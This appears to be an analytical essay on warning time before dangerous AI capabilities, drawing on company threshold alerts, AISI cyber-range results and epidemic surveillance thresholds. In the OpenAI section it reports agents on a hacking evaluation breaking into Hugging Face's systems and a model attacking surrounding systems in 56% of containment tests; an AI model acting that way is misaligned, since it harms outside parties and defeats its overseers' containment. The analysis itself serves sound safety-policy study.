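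Those six months are the first real measure of the gap between High and Critical. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, they amount to about 1.3 doublings. Suppose a company needs six months to prepare for Critical and starts only when its tests show that a model has reached High. If it tests every new model as soon as it can and the tests take two weeks, it will be two weeks late. If it tests only every six months, it could be more than six months late. The true gap may be shorter than six months, because a model treated as High may not have reached that level yet.

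The alert came 25 days before the Critical rating, but both concerned the same model. Astra probably had the skill on 7 August, and OpenAI spent the interval confirming it, so this was not lead time in the usual sense. The time was still useful because OpenAI could stop some of its work. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its training and testing for risky actions, and delayed parts of its development and release.

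By September, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For the remaining requests, about one in twelve, OpenAI relies on separate filters, stricter treatment of accounts it considers risky, and limited access to the most advanced uses. OpenAI then released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days.

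Models rated below Critical, OpenAI's top level, had already caused real damage. Before the August alert, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated no earlier model Critical. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

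OpenAI later built tests around the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of them, while Astra, the more skilled model, did so in none. Harm of this kind depends on how a model behaves and how well the company contains it, and a skill threshold gives little warning of a failure in either.

### The UK institute's cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges provide a record that depends less on company announcements, although companies still decide when AISI gets access to a model. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step corporate network attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

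AISI reported that a later checkpoint of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from the 3 of 10 that *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives for the earlier version. Chance could explain that difference, because if the two versions were equally good, the later one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The later checkpoint's results on "Cooling Tower", the seven-step industrial range, are stronger evidence of a real improvement, because it completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had completed it at all.

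Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimated from public evidence that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helped in practice with discovering them. At AISI's doubling rate, seven months is 1.5 doublings. A jump of that size would have eliminated each completed interval in the table except the year before OpenAI's High level.

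Models compromised AISI's hardest range within eight months of that first success. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute reported that both models had done so in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network was hardened and contained no deliberately planted way in, but it had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating.

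The success rate on this range gave little warning, because it jumped from 0% to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Counting completed steps might have shown how close GPT-5.6 Sol had come. The result also appeared 116 days after OpenAI's August alert, so it confirmed a danger the company had already declared. The success on "The Last Ones" in April was a more useful warning, roughly four months before that alert, though it came from another company's model.

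Another outside test gave less clear evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold. Irregular, a security company, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI defines Critical in terms of hardened systems, and its own experts had seen Astra compromise a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

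Irregular may have used harder targets. Another possible explanation is that GPT-6 Astra is barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, for which Irregular scored them 52% and 51%. The newer model may therefore be less of an advance against a network with people watching it than AISI's result implies. That affects how much harm an attacker could do, but it is a weak reason to delay safeguards, since many networks have nobody watching closely.

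### AI research

In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked well below Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It solved 23% of a set of hard software problems, against Anthropic's cutoff of 50%. It came closer on a test of removing near-duplicates from a data file, where it succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts (13%) against a cutoff of 20%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would get four or fewer successes in about a quarter of 30-attempt tests, so this test alone could not establish that the model was below the cutoff.

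Nine months later, with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic began to report trouble ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, after releasing Opus 4.6, it wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments more subjective than it would like. It still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

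Two weeks later the company rewrote its policy and replaced this threshold with the one based on a doubled pace of progress. Crossing the old threshold no longer had any consequences, so the alert has no end date. Anthropic made its determination under the new threshold in November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5.

Anthropic responded to the alert without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model clearly more capable. The policy would have required a similar document if a model had crossed the threshold, setting out the main risks from a model with goals of its own and how the company had reduced those risks. Anthropic had also done the required work early with ASL-3, at greater expense. This is a sensible response to poor measurement, but it works only if someone has already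 decided what the required work is.

### Time for people outside the companies

With hacking, the interval can also help people who have no say in how the models are built, because they can use the time to repair their own software. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their systems under Project Glasswing. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

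The restriction therefore gave the selected organisations roughly two months before models of this class became widely available. Everyone else had to rely mainly on any fixes those organisations made to shared software. Two months is a short time to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed everywhere, so the safeguards on Fable 5 still had to protect the systems that remained unfixed.

Defenders have longer before comparable skills become available without such safeguards. AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On "The Last Ones", it got as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6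 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the lag has shrunk from 1.3–2.1 doublings to 0.9–1.5, or about four to seven months. An organisation that needs six months to improve its defences would be ready a month early if the lag is seven months and two months late if it is four.

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of similar skill would have been due between August and November 2026. One matching Astra would be due between January and April 2027, counting from Astra's Critical rating. AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat jumps as large as Mythos Preview's, so they could take longer.

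The open models' lower prices shorten the lag further. AISI compared models using equal numbers of tokens, but a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore buy nearly twice as many tokens from GLM-5.2 as from Opus.

In the Lyptus study, each doubling of the token budget lengthened the time horizon about 1.7-fold. If the same held for GLM-5.2, the extra tokens would equal about three months of progress and cut the lag to between one and four months. They may help it less, because the 1.7-fold rate comes from a single closed model and GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the range "The Last Ones" for reasons AISI could not identify. DeepSeek V4-Pro is far cheaper, but it did worse on that range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and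 already behind the best closed models.

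## What epidemics show about delay when cases double

Few AI models have reached a company's threshold so far, but public health agencies have long dealt with quantities that double. In March 2020 governments had to estimate how fast COVID-19 was spreading, choose a response and wait to see whether it worked, all while cases doubled every few days.

### Growth during the delay

Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated doubling times for the European countries with more than 1,000 confirmed cases by 27 March 2020. They fitted an exponential curve to nine days of data from each country, from before restrictions could have had much effect. Doubling times ranged from 2.2 to 4.3 days and averaged just under three. Confirmed case counts rise when a country tests more, but Italian hospital and intensive care admissions, which depend less on testing,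 also doubled every two to three days.

Pellis and colleagues also estimated how long a new measure takes to show up in the data. From 13 March, the UK told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. An infection was therefore counted only after an incubation period of about five days, about five more days before the person reached hospital, and the wait for a test result. In the nine days after 13 March, daily confirmed cases rose about eightfold, or three doublings.

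With a doubling time of $T$, cases grow during a delay by a factor of

$$2^{\text{delay}/T}$$

which is also how the earlier examples calculated the smallest safe buffer for an AI skill.

| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Every 5 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5-fold | 2.6-fold | 2-fold |
| 9 days | 8-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 14 days | 25-fold | 7-fold | 4-fold |
| 21 days | 128-fold | 18-fold | 8-fold |

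The UK government's pandemic modelling group, SPI-M-O, expected new measures to take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions, and estimated that intensive care cases were doubling every three to five days (*Consensus view on Covid-19*, 20 March 2020). On those figures, admissions could grow between 7-fold and 128-fold before a new measure had any visible effect, although the measures already in force made the top of the range unlikely. Hospitals could not expand fast enough to keep up. Pellis and colleagues point out that doubling the number of beds would have given hospitals three more days.

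### A doubling time that was too long

Until 20 March the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) worked with a doubling time of five to six days and thought the country was two to four weeks behind Italy. The most cited estimates at the time relied on a little early data from China. Someone who assumed a six-day doubling time would expect cases to grow 5-fold over a 14-day delay, but they would grow 25-fold if the doubling time were three days.

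Pellis and colleagues presented their three-day estimate to the modelling group on 20 March. Public Health England, a government agency, had independently reached the same figure, and SAGE quickly revised its view. The true doubling time may have been slightly longer. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) gives a mid-March doubling time of 3.7 to 4.2 days. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that confirmed cases in England were growing 1.21-fold a day, or doubling every 3.6 days. These estimates imply 10- to 14-fold growth over 14 days, which is still at least twice the growth that a six-day doubling time predicts.

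Some modelling groups had calculated shorter doubling times earlier but could not persuade the others, according to HuffPost UK's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy*. According to the witness statement, SAGE and the modelling group also wanted comparable estimates from several independent teams, which delayed confirming important results. That rule protects against a single faulty analysis, but at a 3.6-day doubling time, cases grow nearly fourfold during a week spent waiting for a second estimate. Journal review took even longer. Pellis and colleagues waited a month for a review that ended in rejection, enough time for ten doublings at their estimated rate. A year later, the estimates of longer doubling times were still cited most.

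By 13 March it was clear that the UK had several times more cases than previously thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. If it had four times as many, the epidemic was two doublings ahead of the estimate, and about a week had been lost. Undercounting by a constant factor does not distort the growth rate, so the case data could still have given the right doubling time.

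Arnold and colleagues estimated the effect of the delay by simulating the first wave in England with both the voluntary distancing of 17 March and the lockdown of 24 March moved a week earlier. Confirmed cases by 1 June fell by 74%, and deaths fell by about 34,000. Moving both measures two weeks earlier cut cases by 93%. These results follow almost directly from the growth rate. Cases growing 1.21-fold a day multiply by 3.8 in a week, so starting a week earlier leaves about 26% of them. The earlier lockdown could also have been shorter, taking 35 days instead of 69 to bring new cases down to the same level.

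Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated a smaller reduction in deaths. In their model, a lockdown one week earlier reduces first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 25,600. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* gives nearly the same reduction, about 23,000 deaths or 48%. The estimates probably differ because Arnold and colleagues also moved the voluntary measures earlier, and these had already slowed the spread by the time lockdown began. They also assume that people would have complied as well a week earlier, when the danger was less obvious.

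The wrong doubling time explains only some of these deaths. The Inquiry also blames limited testing, a lack of urgency and misleading assurances that the country was prepared. But the BBC reports in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* that the Inquiry criticised government scientists for underestimating the speed of the virus. Pellis and colleagues believe that the corrected estimate was key evidence for closing pubs on 20 March and for the lockdown that followed, though they are describing their own influence.

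England's doubling time in March 2020 was 3.6 days, and METR's for software tasks happens to be 3.6 months, so a month of delay at an AI company allows as many doublings as a day of delay did in England. A developer who still plans with METR's original doubling time of seven months is making about as large an error as SAGE did.

Misjudging the doubling time matters much less when delays are short. Over a two-day delay, cases grow 1.6-fold if they double every three days and 1.3-fold if they double every six. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* models a government that adjusts restrictions according to the latest case counts. When rapid public testing replaced hospital testing, cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to two, total cases fell by 80% and the average level of restrictions fell by 6.7%. The simulated government could react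 more strongly to each new count because the counts were more current. For AI, this is a reason to work on faster testing and response as well as better estimates of the doubling time.

### What a more sensitive test buys

Health agencies can also try to find an outbreak while it is smaller. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, derived a simple approximation for the number of people infected by the time of detection:

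$$C \approx \frac{d \times R_0^{\,g}}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the surveillance system detects an infected person, and $d$ is the number of detections needed to raise the alarm. $R_0$ is the average number of people each case infects, and $g$ is the delay before the result arrives, in generations of infection. The sensitivity $p$ only divides the total, whereas the delay $g$ is an exponent.

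A test that is ten times as sensitive detects an outbreak at a tenth of the size. The time gained is the time the outbreak takes to grow tenfold, which is $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 doublings. That is 10 days at a three-day doubling time and 23 days at seven. A further tenfold improvement adds the same number of days, even if it costs ten times as much. If the more sensitive test takes ten days longer to report, an agency facing a three-day doubling time gains nothing from it.

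Liu and colleagues simulated whether three surveillance systems would have caught COVID-19 sooner in Wuhan. Testing hospital patients with severe symptoms for whole families of viruses would have found it after about 2,300 infections instead of the actual 3,400 or so, a gain of 0.6 doublings, or three days in their model. Wastewater testing would have found it later than it was actually found, after about 4,600 infections, partly because each of Wuhan's treatment plants serves around 650,000 people, which dilutes the signal. It would have helped at plants serving fewer than 480,000. Testing sick air passengers would not have found it sooner, because few people were both ill and travelling.

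The model was wrong by about a week on average when checked against the first detections in US states, so the three-day gain is too small to take literally. It is still good evidence that any gain would have been modest. The same model gives hospital monitoring a lead of 110 weeks for HIV. HIV spreads much more slowly, so each doubling gained adds far more time.

### How far ahead wastewater runs

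People infected with COVID-19 can shed the virus in their stool before they feel ill, so a rise in infections might appear in sewage before it appears in clinic records. In 2020, Peccia, Zulli, Brackney and colleagues measured the virus in sludge from a treatment plant serving about 200,000 people around New Haven, Connecticut. They collected samples almost every day for more than ten weeks and compared the results with several other records of the outbreak.

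| Record that wastewater is compared with | Wastewater's lead |
|---|---|
| Positive tests, by the day of the swab | 0–2 days |
| Hospital admissions | 1–4 days |
| Positive tests, by the day of the report | 6–8 days |

Every row uses the same sludge data. Most of the week-long lead over reported cases came from slow reporting of clinical tests, so a city could have gained most of it by reporting those tests faster. The researchers also dated the sludge results by the day of sampling, although they had frozen the samples. A city would get the same lead if it analysed and reported each sample on the day it was taken.

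Olesen, Imakaev and Duvallet (2021), in *Making Waves*, argue that the lead time wastewater testing gives depends on what an agency wants to know and how widely people are already being tested. If the agency only wants to know whether the virus is present, the lead time is the time between the first detection in sewage and the first detection by any other method. That is close to zero if everyone is tested daily, but if nobody is looking for cases, it is at least the time between when people start shedding the virus and when they develop symptoms, which the paper puts at one to six days.

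An agency that wants to follow a trend usually looks for the delay at which wastewater and case counts match best. Olesen and colleagues list eight studies that estimated wastewater's lead over case counts for this purpose, with results from 0 to 14 days. The longest estimate came from comparing two curves by eye. In their own Boston data, many different delays fitted nearly as well as the best one, so even one city's lead was poorly defined. They think wastewater is mainly valuable as an independent measure, because it doesn't depend on who gets tested. All three researchers worked for Biobot Analytics, which would presumably benefit from a claim of long lead times, so their caution is more convincing.

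Bibby, Bivins and colleagues (2021), in a separate paper also titled *Making waves*, added up the delays in wastewater testing and in clinical testing. They judged from studies of infected monkeys and hospital patients that shedding in stool starts between two days before symptoms and three days after. A wastewater result takes one to three days, because sewage can spend up to 35 hours in the pipes, samplers often collect over 24 hours, and laboratories may wait until they have a full batch. A clinical test taken when symptoms start takes zero to three days.

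In the best case for wastewater testing, shedding starts two days before symptoms and the result arrives one day later. The clinical result arrives three days after symptoms start, so wastewater leads by four days. In the worst case, the clinical result arrives as soon as symptoms start and the wastewater result arrives six days later. If cases double every three days, wastewater testing therefore gives anywhere from 1.3 doublings of warning to two doublings of delay. It does better if clinical tests are scarce or many infected people have no symptoms.

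Later papers do not agree on one lead time for wastewater surveillance. *Wastewater-based surveillance models for COVID-19*, a review, gives leads of 1 to 14 days, depending on the phase of the pandemic and access to testing. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 for Early Warning of COVID-19 Infection Dynamics* cites a range of 1 to 28 days and finds the strongest association at 10 days. A 28-day lead is far longer than Bibby and colleagues' timings allow, so it probably reflects slow or scarce clinical testing, or the method of comparison.

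The lead time also depends on the virus. In Marseille, wastewater led hospital diagnoses by five days for COVID-19 and nine or ten for influenza, but trailed them for respiratory syncytial virus, according to *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)*. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* reports an average lead of 5.2 days, measured from peak to peak. The lead may be different while a wave is still rising, and by the time it peaks, it is too late to prevent most of it.

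In autumn 2022, wastewater reports from Norway's pilot scheme pointed to an increase in infections while the regular weekly reports still described them as stable. But the wastewater readings also rose and fell from week to week for no clear reason, and *Evaluation of the pilot wastewater surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 in Norway* notes that staff could not tell at the time which increases were real. Waiting another week for confirmation would have used up much of the one- to two-week lead.

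### Reading everything in the sample

All these wastewater tests look for a known virus. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle find a virus nobody has seen before. But almost none of that material comes from the virus of interest, so a laboratory has to read an enormous number of fragments to find it.

In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (2025), Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated what percentage of people would be infected by the time sequencing detected a virus. They combined sequencing data from earlier wastewater studies with local infection rates, and counted a virus as detected after 100 fragments. The table shows the percentages for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, at a single site.

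| | Strongest signal | Middle | Weakest signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments read per week, to detect at 1% | 430 million | 1.7 billion | 260 billion |
| Yearly cost, to detect at 1% | $144,000 | $271,000 | $11.8 million |
| Yearly cost, to detect at 0.01% | $1.98 million | $7.87 million | over $1 billion |

Each column uses data from a different study, and differences in sewers and laboratory methods probably explain much of the gap. The number of fragments needed is inversely proportional to the share infected. With a billion fragments a week, a site like the first would detect the virus after about 0.4% of people had caught it, and one like the second after 1.7%. A site like the third would probably miss it.

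Detecting the virus at 0.01% instead of 1% is a hundredfold improvement, or 6.6 doublings. It gives 20 days' more warning if infections double every three days and 46 if they double every seven. For the first site, this added sensitivity costs an extra $1.8 million a year, whether or not a new virus appears. Faster collection and laboratory work can be a cheaper way to gain time. If infections double every three days, cutting two weeks from that work gains as much time as a 25-fold improvement in sensitivity.

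Laboratories can also enrich a sample for chosen viruses before sequencing. With this step, detection at 0.01% costs only $69,100 a year at the first site and $287,000 at the second. But enrichment works for the chosen viruses and may make unexpected ones harder to find. AI testers face a similar choice between tests for a known kind of attack and broader tests that might reveal an unanticipated danger.

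### From infections to AI skills

In an epidemic, the sampling interval and laboratory turnaround add to the response time, just as the evaluation interval and testing time do for AI. Greater sensitivity and faster testing can therefore be compared in both cases by how much time each gains. If a dangerous skill doubles every 3.6 months, an alert threshold ten times lower gives 12 more months of warning, while testing every three months instead of every six shortens the worst-case delay by three months.

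The length of the warning also depends on which dates one compares, as it did in New Haven. For example, Anthropic's 87 days of warning in biology start only at its public announcement.

The 3.3-doubling rule holds for infections because the number being counted is the number that doubles. It is less certain for AI when sensitivity means detecting a lower success rate, because a model's success rate on a fixed task has no simple link to its time horizon. In the earlier example, detecting a success rate of 1% instead of 10% added 13 months of warning under METR's curve, close to what the rule predicts, but only four months under the assumption of a constant failure rate.

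Infections also grow by a known mechanism, since each case causes the next ones. This is why Pellis and colleagues found similar doubling times across much of Europe. An outbreak that doubles every three days takes twelve days to grow sixteenfold. An AI skill can pass a buffer of that size in one release, because developers choose how much to change between models. But developers can also test a model before anyone uses it, whereas health agencies can't hold back the next generation of infections.

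Researchers can also check an epidemic warning system against several waves, as the Marseille team did from 2021 to 2024, but a company's models pass a given threshold for the first time only once. Governments don't necessarily learn from earlier waves, though. The Inquiry found that the UK government again acted too late in autumn 2020, but that when the Delta variant arrived in 2021, all four UK governments delayed lifting restrictions to give vaccination more time.

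A late response to an epidemic can still reverse it. Under lockdown, confirmed cases in England fell by about 4% a day, according to Arnold and colleagues. But the release of an open-weight model can't be reversed, because nobody can take the model back from people who have already downloaded it.

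## How epidemic alert thresholds are set and how well they perform

Health agencies try to avoid responding late by deciding in advance how many cases will trigger a response. Researchers have tested these thresholds against many past outbreaks.

### One weekly count and two cut-offs

Suppose a district normally averages two cases of a disease a week, and officials can raise the alarm at either five cases in a week or ten. If an outbreak doubles every week, the counts go 2, 4, 8, 16, and officials would raise the alarm a week earlier with a cut-off of five than with a cut-off of ten. They would also detect a small outbreak that peaks at eight cases a week, which a cut-off of ten would miss. But chance alone produces five or more cases in about 5% of ordinary weeks. Over a 26-week season with no outbreak, a cut-off of five has a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 0.1%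 for a cut-off of ten.

Officials could instead wait for two weeks in a row with five or more cases, which lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 6%. But in the growing outbreak, the alarm would come in the week with 16 cases, no earlier than with a cut-off of ten.

Waiting the extra week to confirm an alert gives the epidemic time to double. If a dangerous AI skill doubles every 3.6 months, a developer who spends two weeks repeating a surprising test loses only about a seventh of a doubling. Confirming an alert therefore uses up much less warning for AI, as long as the developer doesn't wait for the next scheduled round of tests.

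The sensitivity of an alert rule is the share of real epidemics that trigger an alarm. Its positive predictive value is the share of alarms that correspond to real epidemics. Neither measures timeliness, because an alarm at the peak of an epidemic counts as much as one at the start.

### Meningitis: one threshold to prepare, another to vaccinate

The meningitis belt of sub-Saharan Africa, which runs from Senegal to Ethiopia, has epidemics of bacterial meningitis in the dry season. The vaccines used against most strains protect only briefly, so countries give them once an epidemic has begun. The World Health Organization (WHO) sets two thresholds. At the alert threshold, health workers confirm cases, identify the strain so they can order the right vaccine, and inform the authorities. At the epidemic threshold, they start mass vaccination. Both thresholds start a response, so neither is equivalent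 to a dangerous threshold for an AI skill.

WHO's *Meningitis outbreak response in sub-Saharan Africa* (2014) revised the figures for populations of 30,000 to 100,000.

| Cases per 100,000 people in a week | Before 2014 | From 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | 5 | 3 |
| Epidemic threshold | 10 if the risk was high, otherwise 15 | 10 |

In populations under 30,000, a single case can push the rate above 3 per 100,000, so the thresholds are case counts instead of rates. The threshold is two cases in a week for an alert, and five cases in a week or a doubling of cases within three weeks for vaccination.

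WHO began in 1995 with a single threshold of 15. Leake, Kone and colleagues, in *Early detection and response to meningococcal disease epidemics in sub-Saharan Africa*, tested it on 174 districts in seven countries during the 1997 season. They defined an epidemic as at least 100 cases per 100,000 people between January and May, and 66 districts had one. The threshold detected 64 of these 66 epidemics and gave five false alarms.

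Some of this accuracy follows from the definitions. A district can hardly reach 100 cases per 100,000 in five months without passing 15 per 100,000 in some week, but it may pass that threshold late in the epidemic. Reo, a district in Burkina Faso, gives a better idea of timing. It crossed the threshold in early February, and officials finished vaccinating within two weeks of its second week above the threshold. Leake and colleagues estimate that the vaccination prevented 59% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred, or 46% if the health ministry's lower figure for vaccine coverage is right.

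Weekly cases in Reo still rose from 15 to 159 per 100,000 by mid-March, which is 3.4 doublings in five or six weeks, or one every 10 to 12 days. At that rate, the old thresholds of 5 for an alert and 10 for vaccination gave officials 10 to 12 days to prepare. Lowering the alert threshold to 3 gives them 17 to 21 days, because cases must double 1.7 times to go from 3 to 10.

Reo responded unusually quickly. *Detection of meningococcal meningitis epidemics in Africa* (Lewis, Nathan and colleagues, 2002) reports that a consensus meeting proposed the two-level system because responses often started too late to make much difference. In Nigeria's largest epidemic, cases passed the threshold in November 1995, but a strong response began only in February 1996, according to *Time delays in the response to the Neisseria meningitidis serogroup C outbreak*. More than 11,000 people died. A more sensitive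 threshold would have helped little, because the old one had already given months of warning that went unused.

### How vaccine delivery shaped the 2014 thresholds

WHO reviewed its thresholds because a new vaccine was eliminating epidemics of the main strain, serogroup A. The epidemics that remained, mostly of serogroup W, were fewer and about a fifth smaller. The review used weekly counts from 136 district-years in which serogroup W was the main cause. A threshold of 10 detected epidemics of at least 80 cases per 100,000 with a sensitivity of 92% and a positive predictive value of 67%. Lowering it to 7 raised the sensitivity to 100% but cut the predictive value to 55%.

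For every 100 epidemics, a threshold of 10 would catch 92 and cause about 45 false alarms, while a threshold of 7 would catch all 100 and cause about 82. The lower threshold would lead to between four and five more unnecessary vaccination campaigns for each extra epidemic caught. A campaign to vaccinate 100,000 people against serogroups A, C and W cost about $360,000.

*Response thresholds for epidemic meningitis in sub-Saharan Africa*, by Trotter, Cibrelus and colleagues, compares a lower threshold with faster vaccination. The table gives the cases prevented per event, using WHO's figures from the same analysis.

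| Time from crossing the threshold to starting vaccination | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 17 | 46 |
| 2 weeks | 54 | 71 |

Starting two weeks sooner at the higher threshold prevents more cases than cutting the threshold by more than two thirds. It also lowers the cost per case prevented from $31,200 to $10,600. Trotter and colleagues give these delays as six and four weeks because they include the two weeks people take to develop immunity.

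The experts agreed that countries should vaccinate as soon as possible and within four weeks. They also agreed to lower the alert threshold, since this could bring vaccination forward without requiring extra treatment of individuals. They could not agree on the epidemic threshold, where a false alarm means an unnecessary campaign. In a vote, 60% chose to keep it at 10, and a minority wanted 7. Delays have persisted, and *High-spatial resolution epidemic surveillance of bacterial meningitis in the African meningitis belt* reports that vaccination campaigns often happen around or after the epidemic's peak.

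AI developers could copy the use of separate thresholds for minor and major responses. A low alert threshold would start work that takes few resources, such as designing safeguards and finding specialist testers, and a higher one would delay a release. If a skill doubles every 3.6 months, WHO's gap of 1.7 doublings would put about six months between the two. Some companies already have several levels in their frameworks, but they rarely state how many doublings separate them.

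WHO also recommends vaccinating at-risk people next to an epidemic area, even before their own district reaches the epidemic threshold. An AI company could likewise start preparing when a competitor's model reaches an alert threshold. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's cyber range about four months before OpenAI's August 2026 alert, so this rule would have given OpenAI an earlier start.

Smaller surveillance areas also make local outbreaks easier to detect. Ten cases are 50 per 100,000 in a health area of 20,000 people, but only 4 per 100,000 in a district of 250,000. In simulations for Niger, *Response Strategies against Meningitis Epidemics after Elimination of Serogroup A Meningococci, Niger* (2015) found that the most effective combination was monitoring individual health areas and then vaccinating the whole district. Similarly, an average over many AI skills can hide one fast-growing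 skill.

The accuracy of the thresholds will not transfer as easily to AI evaluations. With 64 of 66 epidemics caught, the true sensitivity is probably at least 90%. An AI rule that caught all of its first three crossings could still have a true sensitivity as low as 37%. Predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, also falls when real events are rare. In 1997, 38% of the districts had epidemics. If only one AI model in fifty had a dangerous skill, about seven of every ten alerts from a test as accurate as the one in Leake's study would be false.

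Meningitis epidemics also end when the rainy season begins, even if nobody responds. AI skills don't decline seasonally, which is a reason for capability evaluations to accept more false alarms than WHO does.

### Judging an alert by the cases it could prevent

Sensitivity can't be calculated without a definition of an epidemic, and there was no standard definition for malaria in Ethiopia. In *Alert Threshold Algorithms and Malaria Epidemic Detection* (2004), Teklehaimanot, Schwartz and colleagues instead estimated how many cases officials could have prevented by acting on each alert. They used weekly counts from health facilities in ten districts, covering almost 690,000 cases over about ten years.

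Each rule gave an alert after cases had been above its cut-off for two weeks in a row. The researchers assumed that control measures, such as spraying insecticide, would start to work two weeks later and last for eight weeks. They counted any cases above the seasonal average during those eight weeks as preventable. They ignored further alerts for six months, assuming the response would prevent another epidemic in that time.

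The best rule overall compared each week's count with the same week in other years. An alert at the 90th percentile means the count was higher than in about nine out of ten of those years.

| Cut-off | Alerts per year | Share of excess cases that were preventable |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.46 | 25.9% |
| 90th | 0.53 | 27.8% |
| 85th | 0.72 | 31.9% |
| 80th | 0.79 | 32.6% |
| 75th | 0.90 | 31.2% |
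| 70th | 0.97 | 29.7% |

With a threshold below the 80th percentile, officials would get more alerts but could prevent fewer cases, because a small rise can trigger the response and cause them to miss the larger one that follows. In Nazareth district, lowering the threshold from the 80th percentile to the 75th, which WHO had recommended, cut the share of cases that could be prevented from 34% to 19%. The size of this effect depends on the six-month gap between alerts, but the problem is realistic wherever a response uses up scarce money or staff.

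The worst rule gave an alert when cases grew quickly from one week to the next. It did only slightly better than choosing dates at random, because the largest proportional jumps came when counts were very low, and a doubling from two cases to four may be chance. An AI alert based on the pace of progress, such as Anthropic's, has a similar weakness when it depends on few measurements. It would be more reliable if used together with an alert based on the level of a skill.

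Teklehaimanot's scoring method could work for AI. Testers could judge an alert threshold by how much of the necessary safeguard work a company could finish between the alert and the point where the skill becomes dangerous. An alert that arrives on the day of release would score close to zero, even if it was correct.

The percentile rule itself would not work for AI models, because it needs a normal level to compare with. Leading models regularly outperform almost everything before them, so nearly every major release would trigger an alert. Even for malaria, the normal level can shift. In *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting*, Nekorchuk, Gebrehiwot and colleagues (2021) had to revisit the choice of rule for an Ethiopian region where malaria declined for years and then returned in 2019. The 2004 study also had an advantage that officials lack, because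 it calculated each year's cut-off from all the other years, including later ones.

### Working backwards from hospital beds

Austin, Texas, derived its COVID-19 alert thresholds from the harm it wanted to avoid. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which the city had used since May 2020.

City leaders first agreed on two goals: to keep hospitals from running out of room and to keep costly restrictions as short as possible. The researchers translated the first goal into a requirement that, with a probability of at least 95%, COVID-19 patients would need no more than the 331 available intensive care beds.

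The system used the seven-day average of new hospital admissions. Confirmed cases were less reliable because they rose and fell with the amount of testing, and deaths came later, weeks after infection.

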